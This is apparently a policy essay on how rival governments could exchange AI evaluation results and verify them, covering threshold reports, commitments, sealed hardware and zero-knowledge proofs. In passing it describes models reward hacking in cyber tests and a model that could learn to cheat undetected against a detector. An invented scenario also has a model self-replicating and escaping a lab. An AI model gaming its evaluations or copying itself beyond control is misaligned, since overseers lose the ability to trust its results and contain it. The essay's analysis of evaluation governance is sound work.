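Both schemes allow evaluators to show governments more than the public sees, but only governments they trust, and neither provides for rivals. A sensible default is to give a rival what the public gets and to require a specific reason for anything more.

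The Forum's tiers would also let a rival guess some test results, a problem that matters less among friends. Eight of the 18 kinds of information can move to another tier depending on what the test found. Some experts want more openness when a model lacks a dangerous ability, whereas researchers may keep most of the details private when it has crossed a threshold. If a rival normally received detailed methods and then stopped receiving them, it could guess the result. The two governments should therefore fix the list of methods in advance, as with the list of domains.

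### Whether openness reduces the risk anyway

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues for sharing much more. The essay's guess that benefits exceed harms by five to ten times covers tasks, testing frameworks and small improvements in agent design, as well as scores. It argues that better understanding would prevent accidents, because developers who underestimate their models protect them too weakly and may wrongly assume that a model can't recognise a test.

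The essay also answers the objection that sharing speeds up AI. If companies spend heavily on larger models and neglect the software that turns them into agents, easy improvements accumulate, and someone will later make them all at once. Making them early leaves fewer to make later. The essay's guess is that speeding up AI by a day now through better agents slows it by half a day later, when time to prepare is about twice as valuable. On those figures, the loss and gain roughly cancel out.

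This works only if one counts days for the world as a whole. Suppose the sender is six months ahead and passes on a method that saves the rival's laboratories a month. Even if the rival later loses half that gain because it has used up an easy improvement, the sender's lead has shrunk by about two weeks. The essay's calculation includes nothing to offset that loss. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports the view of Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. If he is right, American officials will probably care about losing two weeks.

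Other parts of the argument apply better to rivals. According to the essay, laborious work in particular fields will probably matter more than general tricks, which several groups tend to discover independently. That suggests sharing general methods freely and protecting field-specific work, such as a carefully built set of cyber tasks. The sender also benefits if the rival uses a shared method to prevent an accident whose effects would have crossed the border.

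The essay suggested that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. That expectation has held up poorly, because UK AISI found cheating throughout its cyber evaluations. The finding weakens the case for speeding up agents but strengthens the case for sharing ways to detect cheating, because both countries need them and they do little to make a model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar judgement about methods for evaluating the systems that monitor and control models.

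### Making results comparable

Exchanging methods can make two sides' results comparable, even if neither learns a new technique. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results on a public set of primary-school maths problems. All three first gave the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, with Singapore's at 89.9%.

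The institutes then compared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's final answer in different ways and that they had set different limits on the length of its output. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the United Kingdom and 96.4% for the United States. More than three-fifths of the mistakes Singapore had originally counted against the model were therefore not the model's.

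The institutes could tell that something was wrong because they had all tested the same model. If each had tested a secret model of its own, they might have mistaken the gap in scores for a real difference in ability. Two rivals who exchanged scores for their secret models without first comparing methods could make the same mistake.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on a reading test. The United Kingdom's score was 73.3, Singapore's was 77.5, and the United States', after extra work on its prompts, was 82.7. None of these is the "true" score, because each reflects a different amount of effort. Comparing methods in this way can easily reveal how an institute elicits a model's capabilities, which was harmless for a reading test but might not be for a cyber test.

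The network then moved on to harder subjects. Its second joint exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, which Seah and colleagues describe, covered agents, with a separate part on cyber security. The European Commission's AI Office was one of three members to run the cyber tests, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Neither the United States nor China took part in the third exercise.

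Tests of agents can go wrong in more ways than a maths quiz. On about half of the 79 tasks in the easier cyber benchmark, the same model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so the number of attempts matters here as much as in the invented case. An automated scan of the transcripts also showed that the agent had trouble with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but in very few easy ones. Some of the hard tasks may have been hard only because of how the testers set them up.

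Even these partners were careful about what they disclosed. They used public benchmarks for the cyber tests, and they identified the models only by letter, so readers learn much about testing but almost nothing about which company's model is more dangerous. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members later changed the network's name and mandate to focus on measurement. Two members, the Singaporean and Korean institutes, have since gone further by combining their scenarios, tools and scoring criteria to test whether agents leak data during routine office work, according to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

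Washington and Beijing could copy the 2024 pilot without much risk. Each would run a public, harmless test on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, and the two teams would work out why their scores differed. Next, they could agree on a baseline for more sensitive tests, with the same simple tools and limits on effort. Lee and Brumley, for example, give every model the same six tools and at most 300 turns. Each government could keep its best elicitation methods secret and still produce a comparable score, though the baseline would understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

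Much of the software for this is already available. The pilot used two platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and Bucknall and colleagues think that general frameworks like these probably don't expose sensitive information. The recipient may face the greater risk, since a rival's code could contain a backdoor. The recipient should inspect the code and run it on computers that hold nothing valuable.

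### Sorting the methods

The following sorting is for exchanges between rivals, and it is stricter than anything the companies or allied institutes use among themselves.

| Decision | Kinds of method |
|---|---|
| Safe to publish | Definitions of incidents and thresholds; rules for counting attempts and reporting uncertainty; report templates; general testing software; benchmarks that are already public; tests for false or biased answers |
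| Shareable after review | The effort behind elicitation, in outline; ways to detect cheating and evaluation awareness; principles for isolating a model; outlines of threat models; sample tasks without hazardous details |
| To be withheld | Hazardous tasks and their answers; private test sets; unpublished automatic graders for dangerous abilities; detailed elicitation recipes, especially those that involve extra training; ways past safeguards; simulations of real national systems |

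The first row is fairly uncontroversial, and Thurnherr would also share evaluation standards freely among partner institutes. The middle row needs review because whether a method can be shared depends on the level of detail. "Keep test machines off the internet" is harmless advice, but a diagram of how one laboratory does it would help an intruder. Methods for detecting cheating carry a less obvious risk, since a developer could train a model against the detector until it learned to cheat undetected.

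A reviewer should first check whether the method is already public, because the other questions hardly matter if it is. If it isn't, the reviewer should ask whether the method would improve a model outside the test, whether a developer could use it as an automatic reward, whether it contains knowledge the rival lacks, and whether the sender relies on keeping it secret, as with a private test set. A yes to any of these questions is a good reason to remove the sensitive part or withhold the method.

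These decisions need an expiry date. The Forum suggests that details of a weakness could circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A method can also become more sensitive over time. Step-by-step reasoning did not work very well on GPT-3, so a reviewer in 2020 would probably have approved sharing it without much thought.

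## Reporting only aggregates or threshold crossings

To warn a rival about a danger, a government has to disclose something about its test results, because explaining only how it tests wouldn't reveal the danger. It can limit the disclosure to an aggregate score or to whether a model crossed a threshold.

An invented example makes it easier to compare ways of removing detail from a finding. Suppose a government tests unreleased models from its three leading developers for autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running without human help. The test has 50 tasks, such as renting a server, copying the model's parameters to it and restarting after someone switches a machine off. Developer A's model completes 15 tasks (30%), Developer B's completes 18 (36%) and Developer C's completes 30 (60%). The threshold is half the tasks, so only C's model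 has crossed it. The government wants to warn its rival about the danger without revealing C's score.

| Form | The message | What it hides | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "One of our models has crossed our threshold for autonomous replication." | The score and the developer | Test its own models for the same ability |
| Range | "Our strongest model completes between 50% and 74% of the tasks." | The exact score and the developer | Judge roughly how serious the danger is |
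| Pooled figure | "Our three leading developers' models average 42%." | Each developer's score, and the crossing | Follow the general trend |
| Dated crossing | "A model first managed 8-hour replication tasks in June, and 16-hour ones in October." | The score on the 50 tasks | Plan when its own precautions must be ready |
| Delayed report | "Developer C's model scored 60% last October," sent in April | What newer models can do | Check earlier reports and improve its own tests |

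### Verdicts and ranges

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a verdict carries at most 1 bit. A score in whole percentages has 101 possible values, so it carries up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. With only 50 tasks, there are 51 possible scores and the limit falls to about 5.7 bits. A verdict the rival already expects carries much less than 1 bit, averaging 0.14 bits if the rival thinks a crossing is 98% likely.

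Bits measure how far a message narrows the possibilities, not how much the message is worth. In the earlier case, a rival's decision to harden its networks depended only on whether the model had crossed the threshold. A rival that put the chance at 30% gained 21 from the verdict, and the exact score would have added nothing. The extra bits in a score mostly help other readers, such as a laboratory director who wants to know how far behind the laboratory is. A bare verdict therefore gives a defender most of what it needs, although it could also lead a government to fund a crash programme.

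If the rival may choose its own thresholds, it can narrow down the best score by asking whether it is above 50%, then above 75%, then above 62%, and so on. Seven answers are always enough to find a whole-percentage score, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities. The sender should therefore answer only about thresholds that both sides fixed in advance. Even then, the rival can learn from a series of reports when a score crossed a threshold, and once it expects regular reports, it will also learn something from a missing one.

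The recipient loses less precision from a range than it may seem, because the exact score is itself only an estimate. If the 50 tasks are a fair sample of all such tasks, 30 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 45% to about 74%, and the band from 50% to 74% covers most of that uncertainty. But the sender must fix the edges of the bands before the test. If it instead sets them ten points either side of C's score, it will report "50% to 70%", and the rival can recover the exact score by taking the midpoint.

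### Pooled figures

The average of 42% hides the most important fact, that C's model has crossed the 50% threshold. Because the average is below the threshold, a recipient might reasonably relax.

Reporting only the average also protects C's score poorly. If A, B and C average 42%, their scores add up to 126. Once A and B publish their scores of 30% and 36%, anyone can subtract 66 from 126 and find C's 60%. Even if only A publishes, the other two scores must add up to 96, so at least one of them is 48% or higher.

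A rival may not have to wait for publication, because it can test released models itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the February edition of Shanghai AI Laboratory's study, selected 13 named American and Chinese models for tests of risks that include self-replication. A rival using a different test could only estimate the scores to subtract from the aggregate, but an estimate might be enough to tell which developer is ahead.

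Updates cause another leak. Suppose C replaces its model while A and B change nothing, and the three-way average rises from 42% to 46%. C's score must have risen by 12 points, three times the rise in the average, from 60% to 72%.

Coarser rounding makes individual scores harder to infer. If the sender rounds the average to the nearest five points and reports "about 40%", C's score could be anything from 48% to 60% even after A and B have published theirs. A larger pool also helps: with ten developers and an average rounded to a whole percentage, the tenth score stays uncertain by about ten points after the other nine have published. But a country may not have ten developers near the frontier, and adding weak ones would lower the average until it indicated very little about danger.

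For a warning, a count such as "one of three models has crossed the threshold" is better than an average, which can hide the crossing. The rival can still identify the model if the other two developers announce that theirs have not crossed. An average over both countries would not disguise either country's own average, because each government knows its own developers' scores and can subtract them.

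### Dates and delays

In the dated report, the longest tasks that a model could complete in at least half its attempts went from 8 hours in June to 16 hours in October. The rival learns that this length doubled in four months, so it can expect 32-hour tasks around February. If the rival knows when its own models crossed the same two thresholds, it can also work out how far ahead or behind it is.

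The sender can make this estimate less precise by giving less exact dates. If it names only the month, the gap could be from three to five months. If it names only the quarter, the gap could be from three to nine months. A rival that expects a doubling every nine months will plan very differently from one that expects it every three. Two dates are also weak evidence of a trend, since progress comes in jumps as developers finish new models.

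A delay protects the sender only if the rival can't project the old result forward. Dated crossings undo much of that protection because the rival can use them to estimate the rate of progress. At the rate above, six months is one and a half doublings, so a rival that hears in April about a model that managed 16-hour tasks in October can guess that the newest models now manage tasks of about 45 hours.

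Delay also works poorly for urgent dangers. If C's model can copy itself, the rival's laboratories need to know in October. The sender could report the verdict at once and the score after C has released the model. The rival could then use the score to see what the verdict had meant.

### Why allied institutes treat the release date as a dividing line

Thurnherr divides information similarly in her proposal for what the British and American institutes should share with allied ones. She asks whether a piece of information includes proprietary research, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it by default. If either is a clear yes, they should keep it from the wider network, though they might still give it to particular trusted allies. They should decide unclear cases individually.

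Pre-deployment results fall in the most restricted class if the institutes would share them before the model's release. One reason is that a foreign competitor could use a leaked result to catch up. The other is that companies want to protect valuable information about an unreleased product. Where no law compels them to cooperate, they may stop giving an institute access if it shares too widely, leaving it with fewer results for anyone. After release, disclosure is less likely to damage the institute's relationship with the company, so the same results move to the middle class, where the level of detail matters.

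Thurnherr says that her categories are too broad and that later work should split them, since results on some topics are much more sensitive than others. The five reduced forms are one way to split them, because a verdict and a full set of scores carry different risks even when they come from the same test.

Her sorting assumes that most of the harm comes from a leak. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) lists ten members that planned to attend the network's first meeting, so an institute sharing a document with all the others would have nine recipients. If each had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17%. A rival that receives the document directly is certain to have it, so the expected harm is about six times as great. If it is a close decision whether to share information with allies,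 that information is therefore usually too sensitive to share with a rival.

Adan and colleagues suggest that methods for testing national-security risks may be best shared only among institutes with existing intelligence-sharing relationships. Washington and Beijing have no such relationship, so this exception for trusted allies does not apply to their bilateral talks either.

The release date makes less sense as a dividing line, however, when the danger could cross a border before release. A model that can replicate might escape from the laboratory, and its developer might use it internally for months or never release it. Thurnherr would not share the full result for an unreleased model with allies, but in this case the verdict alone can be worth sending to a rival, even though it reveals that the model exists.

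Thurnherr accepts that each jurisdiction may rightly want to set its own risk thresholds. Allies can use different thresholds because they can often ask each other for the underlying scores. Rivals who share only whether a model crossed a threshold can't do that, so they would have to agree on the threshold first.

### What "crossed" means

Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons illustrate how much a verdict leaves out. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

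Each of those answers is qualified. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that a model has reached CB-1, and that it treats its models as having reached it as a precaution. It holds its judgement that the model has not reached CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and it still restricted access to certain kinds of biological research, as it had for the previous model. If Washington passed on "CB-1 yes, CB-2 no" without comment, Beijing might mistake a precaution for a measured result, or see the extra restrictions and suspect that a CB-2 result was being concealed.

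The experts behind the verdict didn't fully agree either. Anthropic asked them to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading specialist. Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

A verdict can stay the same while the model improves. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same two verdicts in July, although it later judged that Mythos 5.1 was modestly better in chemistry and biology. A rival that received only the verdicts would have seen no change over the summer. A rating can also change for reasons largely unrelated to ability. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber tests.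 Without that explanation, a rival would probably assume that Anthropic's models had become more dangerous.

The wording of a threshold can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 previously concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now concerns whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a foreign reader could reasonably wonder whether a model might cross one version and not the other. A threshold report should therefore specify which version it used.

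Even if two countries word a threshold identically, they might not be able to reproduce each other's verdicts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that the CB-2 judgement depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. A rival could copy an automated test exactly, but it would have to find its own experts, who might judge more or less generously.

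Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework also has two levels, the warning level and the red line mentioned earlier, but they do not seem to match Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's levels concern different weapons and different people, while a warning level and a red line sound more like two stages on the way to the same harm. A negotiator might still treat the warning level as CB-1 and the red line as CB-2, because the laboratory's 2025 verdicts on biological and chemical risk look so similar to Anthropic's.

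The tests behind them differ too. Liu and colleagues describe some of the biological and chemical tests in the laboratory's framework as measuring both a model's knowledge and how often it refuses to answer. Anthropic ran much of its testing on a version without safeguards, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The same model could therefore look dangerous in Anthropic's tests but safe in Shanghai's because it refused to answer. The comparison is also out of date, since the February 2026 edition updated five other areas but not biology and chemistry.

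The countries in the invented case would also need to agree on what counts as a crossing. Liu and colleagues define self-replication as deploying a complete, working copy on another machine without human supervision. If A's model did that once among its 15 successes, it would meet their definition, although it is well below the invented government's threshold. If the two countries used these different standards, one would report three crossings where the other reported one.

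To report threshold crossings, the two sides would have to agree on which harm and which actors the threshold covers, which tasks count, whether safeguards are on, and how many attempts and how much computing time the model gets. They would also need a measure that both could apply. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether a model is close to replacing the company's own researchers, and a laboratory in Beijing could not use that test.

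It would be useful to allow "inconclusive" as an answer alongside "crossed" and "not crossed". Anthropic gave that answer for a test of online influence campaigns in which a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range associated with a threshold. The test seemed too easy to separate strong models, and its targets were simulated people. Either of the other two answers would have been misleading.

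Negotiating a threshold can also reveal information. If one government insists on a threshold at 16-hour replication tasks, the other may guess that its rival's models are close to that level. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a series of thresholds at 4, 16, 64 and 256 hours. Spacing the thresholds widely would also mean fewer reports. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, a country would cross a threshold about every eight months.

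### Who has proposed notification by threshold

In coverage of the current talks, the proposal closest to threshold reporting comes from Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge. He told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He said they would probably also need dedicated technical staff. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

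Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the threshold to be higher, at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separated deliberate attacks from accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. In comments published in The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash.

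These suggestions concern events, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do. In the invented case, C's model has harmed nobody, so it would not meet Chan's bar, though it might fall under Sisson's second kind of incident if it had copied itself without being told to. Otherwise the rival would hear nothing until a model had escaped, which is late for a warning about replication. However, events are easier for both sides to recognise, and reporting them requires much less agreement about tests.

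Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something closer to a domestic capability trigger. As The Indian Express describes it, evaluators inside each laboratory would have continuing access during training, and checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. These evaluators could supply the verdicts that rival powers exchange. In the same interview, the China technology analyst Poe Zhao said that Chinese rules do not give outside evaluators a continuing role inside laboratories. Regulators can inspect training data, algorithms and risks before launch, but most duties depend on whether a company offers a service to the public. Beijing might therefore have no independent verdict to share about a model that a company used only internally.

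In 2024, Adan and colleagues proposed a different kind of partial sharing, in which the network of allied institutes could admit particular Chinese experts, university centres or research organisations as associate or observer members with access to selected resources. This would restrict the Chinese members to certain kinds of material, but the network would still have to decide whether to include any evaluation results.

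### What a rival can do with a short report

Reporting that a model has crossed a threshold is enough for a basic warning. If Beijing learns that an American model has crossed an agreed replication threshold, it can order its own laboratories to run the same test and check that their systems are isolated. It doesn't need to know the model's score or which developer built it.

An exchange of verdicts can also create common knowledge, which means that both governments know about the danger, know that the other knows, and so on. This matters for precautions that work only if both sides take them. Suppose each government could require companies that rent out computers to check who their customers are. If only one did, a replicating model could rent machines in the other country. Say the rule costs each government 10 and brings it a benefit of 30 if both adopt it, but nothing if only one does.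 A government should adopt the rule only if it thinks the chance that the other will follow is above one in three. If each privately sees the danger but puts that chance at 20%, neither adopts the rule. If an exchange of verdicts raises both estimates to 50%, both adopt it and each gains a net 20.

The two governments could also agree in advance on what each will do after a crossing, so that a yes-or-no report would be enough to trigger the precautions. But burdensome precautions give a developer or government a reason to avoid finding a crossing, for instance by testing with few attempts and weak tools. Anthropic's extra restrictions below CB-2 suggest a way to reduce this incentive. If some precautions begin before the threshold, crossing it changes less, and testers have less reason to avoid finding a crossing.

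The recipient of a short report has to trust it unless the sender can show that it is true without revealing the underlying data. This matters less when the recipient is considering an easy precaution, such as checking that test machines are isolated, than when considering a disruptive one, such as pausing a training run.

A report that a threshold was crossed also doesn't help the recipient work out what went wrong. The recipient can't tell whether C's model stole passwords, rented servers under a false name or exploited a flaw in the software meant to contain it, and each would need a different fix. An exact score wouldn't show this either. If the sender added that the model had paid for servers with stolen card details, the recipient could ask its cloud companies to check new accounts, while still learning very little about how far ahead C was.

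## Proving a result without showing it

A government that is told only "not crossed" will want proof before it gives up anything important in response. The obvious proof is the scores, transcripts and models that the sender withheld. Arms negotiators have long had the same difficulty, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that it is the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons.

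### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. A deal between them requires monitoring to reveal enough that cheating isn't worthwhile (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned (the security requirement).

If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the transparency requirement is:

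[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, G is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapons than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 30, G is 100 and k is 2. An attempt is worth 18, and τ must be at least 50% to deter it. If G rises to 130, τ must be at least 75%. A state that can't safely accept monitoring with τ above 60% could make a deal in the first case but not in the second.

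Coe and Vaynman find that, without the security requirement, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the monitored state loses nothing by opening up. Iraq in the 1990s shows why states do lose something. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that refuses to hand over its test logs may likewise have nothing to hide about the result.

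Deals have dealt with this trade-off in two ways. Coe and Vaynman call a deal closed when each side can monitor the other well enough without its help. The great powers limited large warships between the world wars without inspections, because nobody could hide a battleship for the years it took to build. In an open deal, the monitored state cooperates, but in a way that protects its other secrets. Negotiations on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty stalled in the early 1980s over an American proposal for inspections at any time and place. They succeeded after the United States proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

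Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the cases are better evidence that the trade-off can block a deal than of how often it does. Their argument still fits AI evaluations well. They expect the trade-off to be worst when a capability is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products, and when other secrets sit in the same place. A frontier model meets all these conditions, and the computers that test it may also be training its successor. Open-weight models are an exception. Washington can check a Chinese report on one by running its own tests on the model, so such reports could support a closed deal.

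For closed models, the two sides need a counterpart to the INF sensor that would confirm one fact about a test and reveal little else. Researchers are working on several candidates. Bucknall and colleagues rate verification research as relatively safe for rivals to share.

### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets a government fix a result now and reveal it later. It works in three steps:

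1. The sender writes the result in a file and adds a long random string.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and gives the rival the fingerprint.
3. When it is ready, it hands over the file. The rival computes the fingerprint again and checks that the two match.

With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint, so the sender can't change the result after sending the fingerprint. The random string stops a rival from guessing the result. Without it, a rival could compute the fingerprints of all 51 possible scores on a 50-task test and see which one matched.

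This technique is mature and costs almost nothing. It would suit the delayed reports in the replication example, since the sender could commit to the score in October and reveal it in April. It could also help after an accident. If an American model got into a Chinese network in March, Washington could open a January commitment to a report of similar escapes in its tests. Beijing would then know that Washington had not invented the report after the accident.

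But the file may have been false from the start. A dishonest sender could also commit to two files, one with the result "crossed" and one with "not crossed", and later open whichever suited it. The two governments can prevent this by numbering the commitments, allowing only one per agreed test, and requiring the sender to open them all by a fixed date. Regular commitments would also reveal that tests took place.

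A sender can commit to many results at once and open only some of them. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks. The sender computes a fingerprint for each result, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To open one result while keeping the other 999 hidden, the sender reveals that result and about ten of the other fingerprints, which is enough for the rival to recompute the final fingerprint.

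### Checking a random sample

A rival can use such a commitment to audit a report without seeing all of it. The sender commits to every task result, the rival picks some at random, and the sender reveals those. If a share f of a large set of results is false and the rival checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false result is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 10% are false and the rival checks 20, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

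| Share of results that are false | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

Checking a sample of results is less likely to expose a false report when the true score is close to the threshold, because the sender has to falsify fewer results. Suppose the threshold is half of 1,000 tasks and the model completes 600. To report "not crossed", the sender has to turn at least 101 successes into failures. That is about 10% of the results, so 20 checks would probably find a falsified one. If the model completes 510, the sender needs to change 11, and 20 checks would find one only about 20% of the time.

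The audit also reveals part of what the sender wanted to hide. If 12 of the 20 opened results are successes, the rival can infer that the true score is between about 36% and 81%. The rival also sees 20 transcripts and any information they contain about the tasks and the elicitation method.

The sender must commit before the rival picks results, because a sender that knew the picks could make sure that those results were true. The choice must also be random. If the sender doesn't trust the rival to choose fairly, each side can commit to a random number, then both can reveal their numbers and use the sum to make the choice.

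*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses the same formula to check the work of companies that sell access to AI models. In one mode, nobody is present to pick the sample, so it is calculated from the company's own commitment. A dishonest company could then try slightly different commitments until one produced a convenient sample. Allowing for 2⁶⁴ such attempts raises the number of checks needed to catch a 10% falsehood to 691 in each of three categories. Two governments can avoid most of the extra checks by having someone on the other side choose the sample.

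A more basic difficulty is that an opened result may be fake. A transcript of a failed attempt looks much the same whether the model really failed or someone made the transcript up, so the rival needs evidence that a particular model produced it.

### Evaluation inside sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the software it is running, using a key that nobody can extract if the chip works as intended.

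Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to test a model that the tester can't see, with questions that the developer can't see:

1. The sealed area starts up with public software, creates an encryption key, and signs a statement that identifies the software and the key.
2. The developer and the tester each check the statement. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the tester does the same with the test program and questions.
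3. The sealed area runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. It signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to that result, and publishes it in a public log.

Anyone who later uses the model through the same kind of hardware can check that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log. Rivals could limit the overall result to whether the model crossed a threshold, and the tester could use private tasks without revealing them.

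Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype, but only for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to fit the memory. They ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with 500 prompts from each of three ordinary benchmarks. The prototype had to use general-purpose processors instead of AI chips, and it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU). It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on the GPU. They expect that sealed GPUs could bring the extra cost down to about five times.

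At the prototype's speed, generating the 73.1 million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run would take about 15 months. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU. Differences in how much text each could process at once may explain part of the gap. A sealed test on a compressed model could therefore certify a score that is accurate for that model but lower than the full version would get.

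Sealed GPUs now exist, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) judges current versions typically unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The paper is a summary by the research group FAR.AI of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers. Companies are moving slowly towards sealed hardware. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published in June 2025 what they described as an early sketch of a scheme in which a server releases encryption keys only to machines that have started up with the expected software. noze adds that, in practice, companies can currently show auditors only a log.

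Physical access is a more serious problem for rivals than cost. noze reports that NVIDIA itself says the sealed mode on its H100 chip does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks. A government that tests its own model in its own building has the chip on site and could spend as long as it liked attacking it. The AViD summary concludes that signed statements from hardware in an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own when that adversary is a state.

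The summary suggests adding external sensors that measure power use or other physical signs of activity. These would show roughly what the machines are doing, without the detail, which is useful when the other side fears espionage. Such sensors resemble the INF sensor more closely than anything inside the chip does.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. It relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a scheme in which a company publishes a commitment to its model, then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

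Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. The prover turns each multiplication into an equation between polynomials that holds for every value of a variable z if the multiplication is correct. The checker tests the equation at one random z. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million values, so if z is chosen from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, a wrong multiplication has less than a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of passing. The prover uses committed numbers throughout and masks them with random ones, so the checker learns that the equation holds but not which numbers went into it.

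*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this to something very close to a test score. The prover makes public the model's architecture, the test material, a commitment to the weights and the claimed number, but keeps the weights and all the intermediate steps secret. A rival that accepted such a proof would know that the committed model earned the claimed number on that material. It would also know the model's size and design, which many companies would consider a serious disclosure. Because the test material is public, this form does not suit hazardous tasks. For a threshold report, the sender would have to prove that "the score is below 50%" instead of "the score is 42%", which is a small mathematical addition.

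Proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that a system called zkLLM would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate was probably too high even then, because it multiplies the time for one step by 2,000, although a single proof can cover many tokens at once. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. By November 2026, Solberg had proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU (*Sable*, 2026). Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a much larger model.

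| System | Parameters in the model | Reported speed | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second | About 18.8 MB | Yes |

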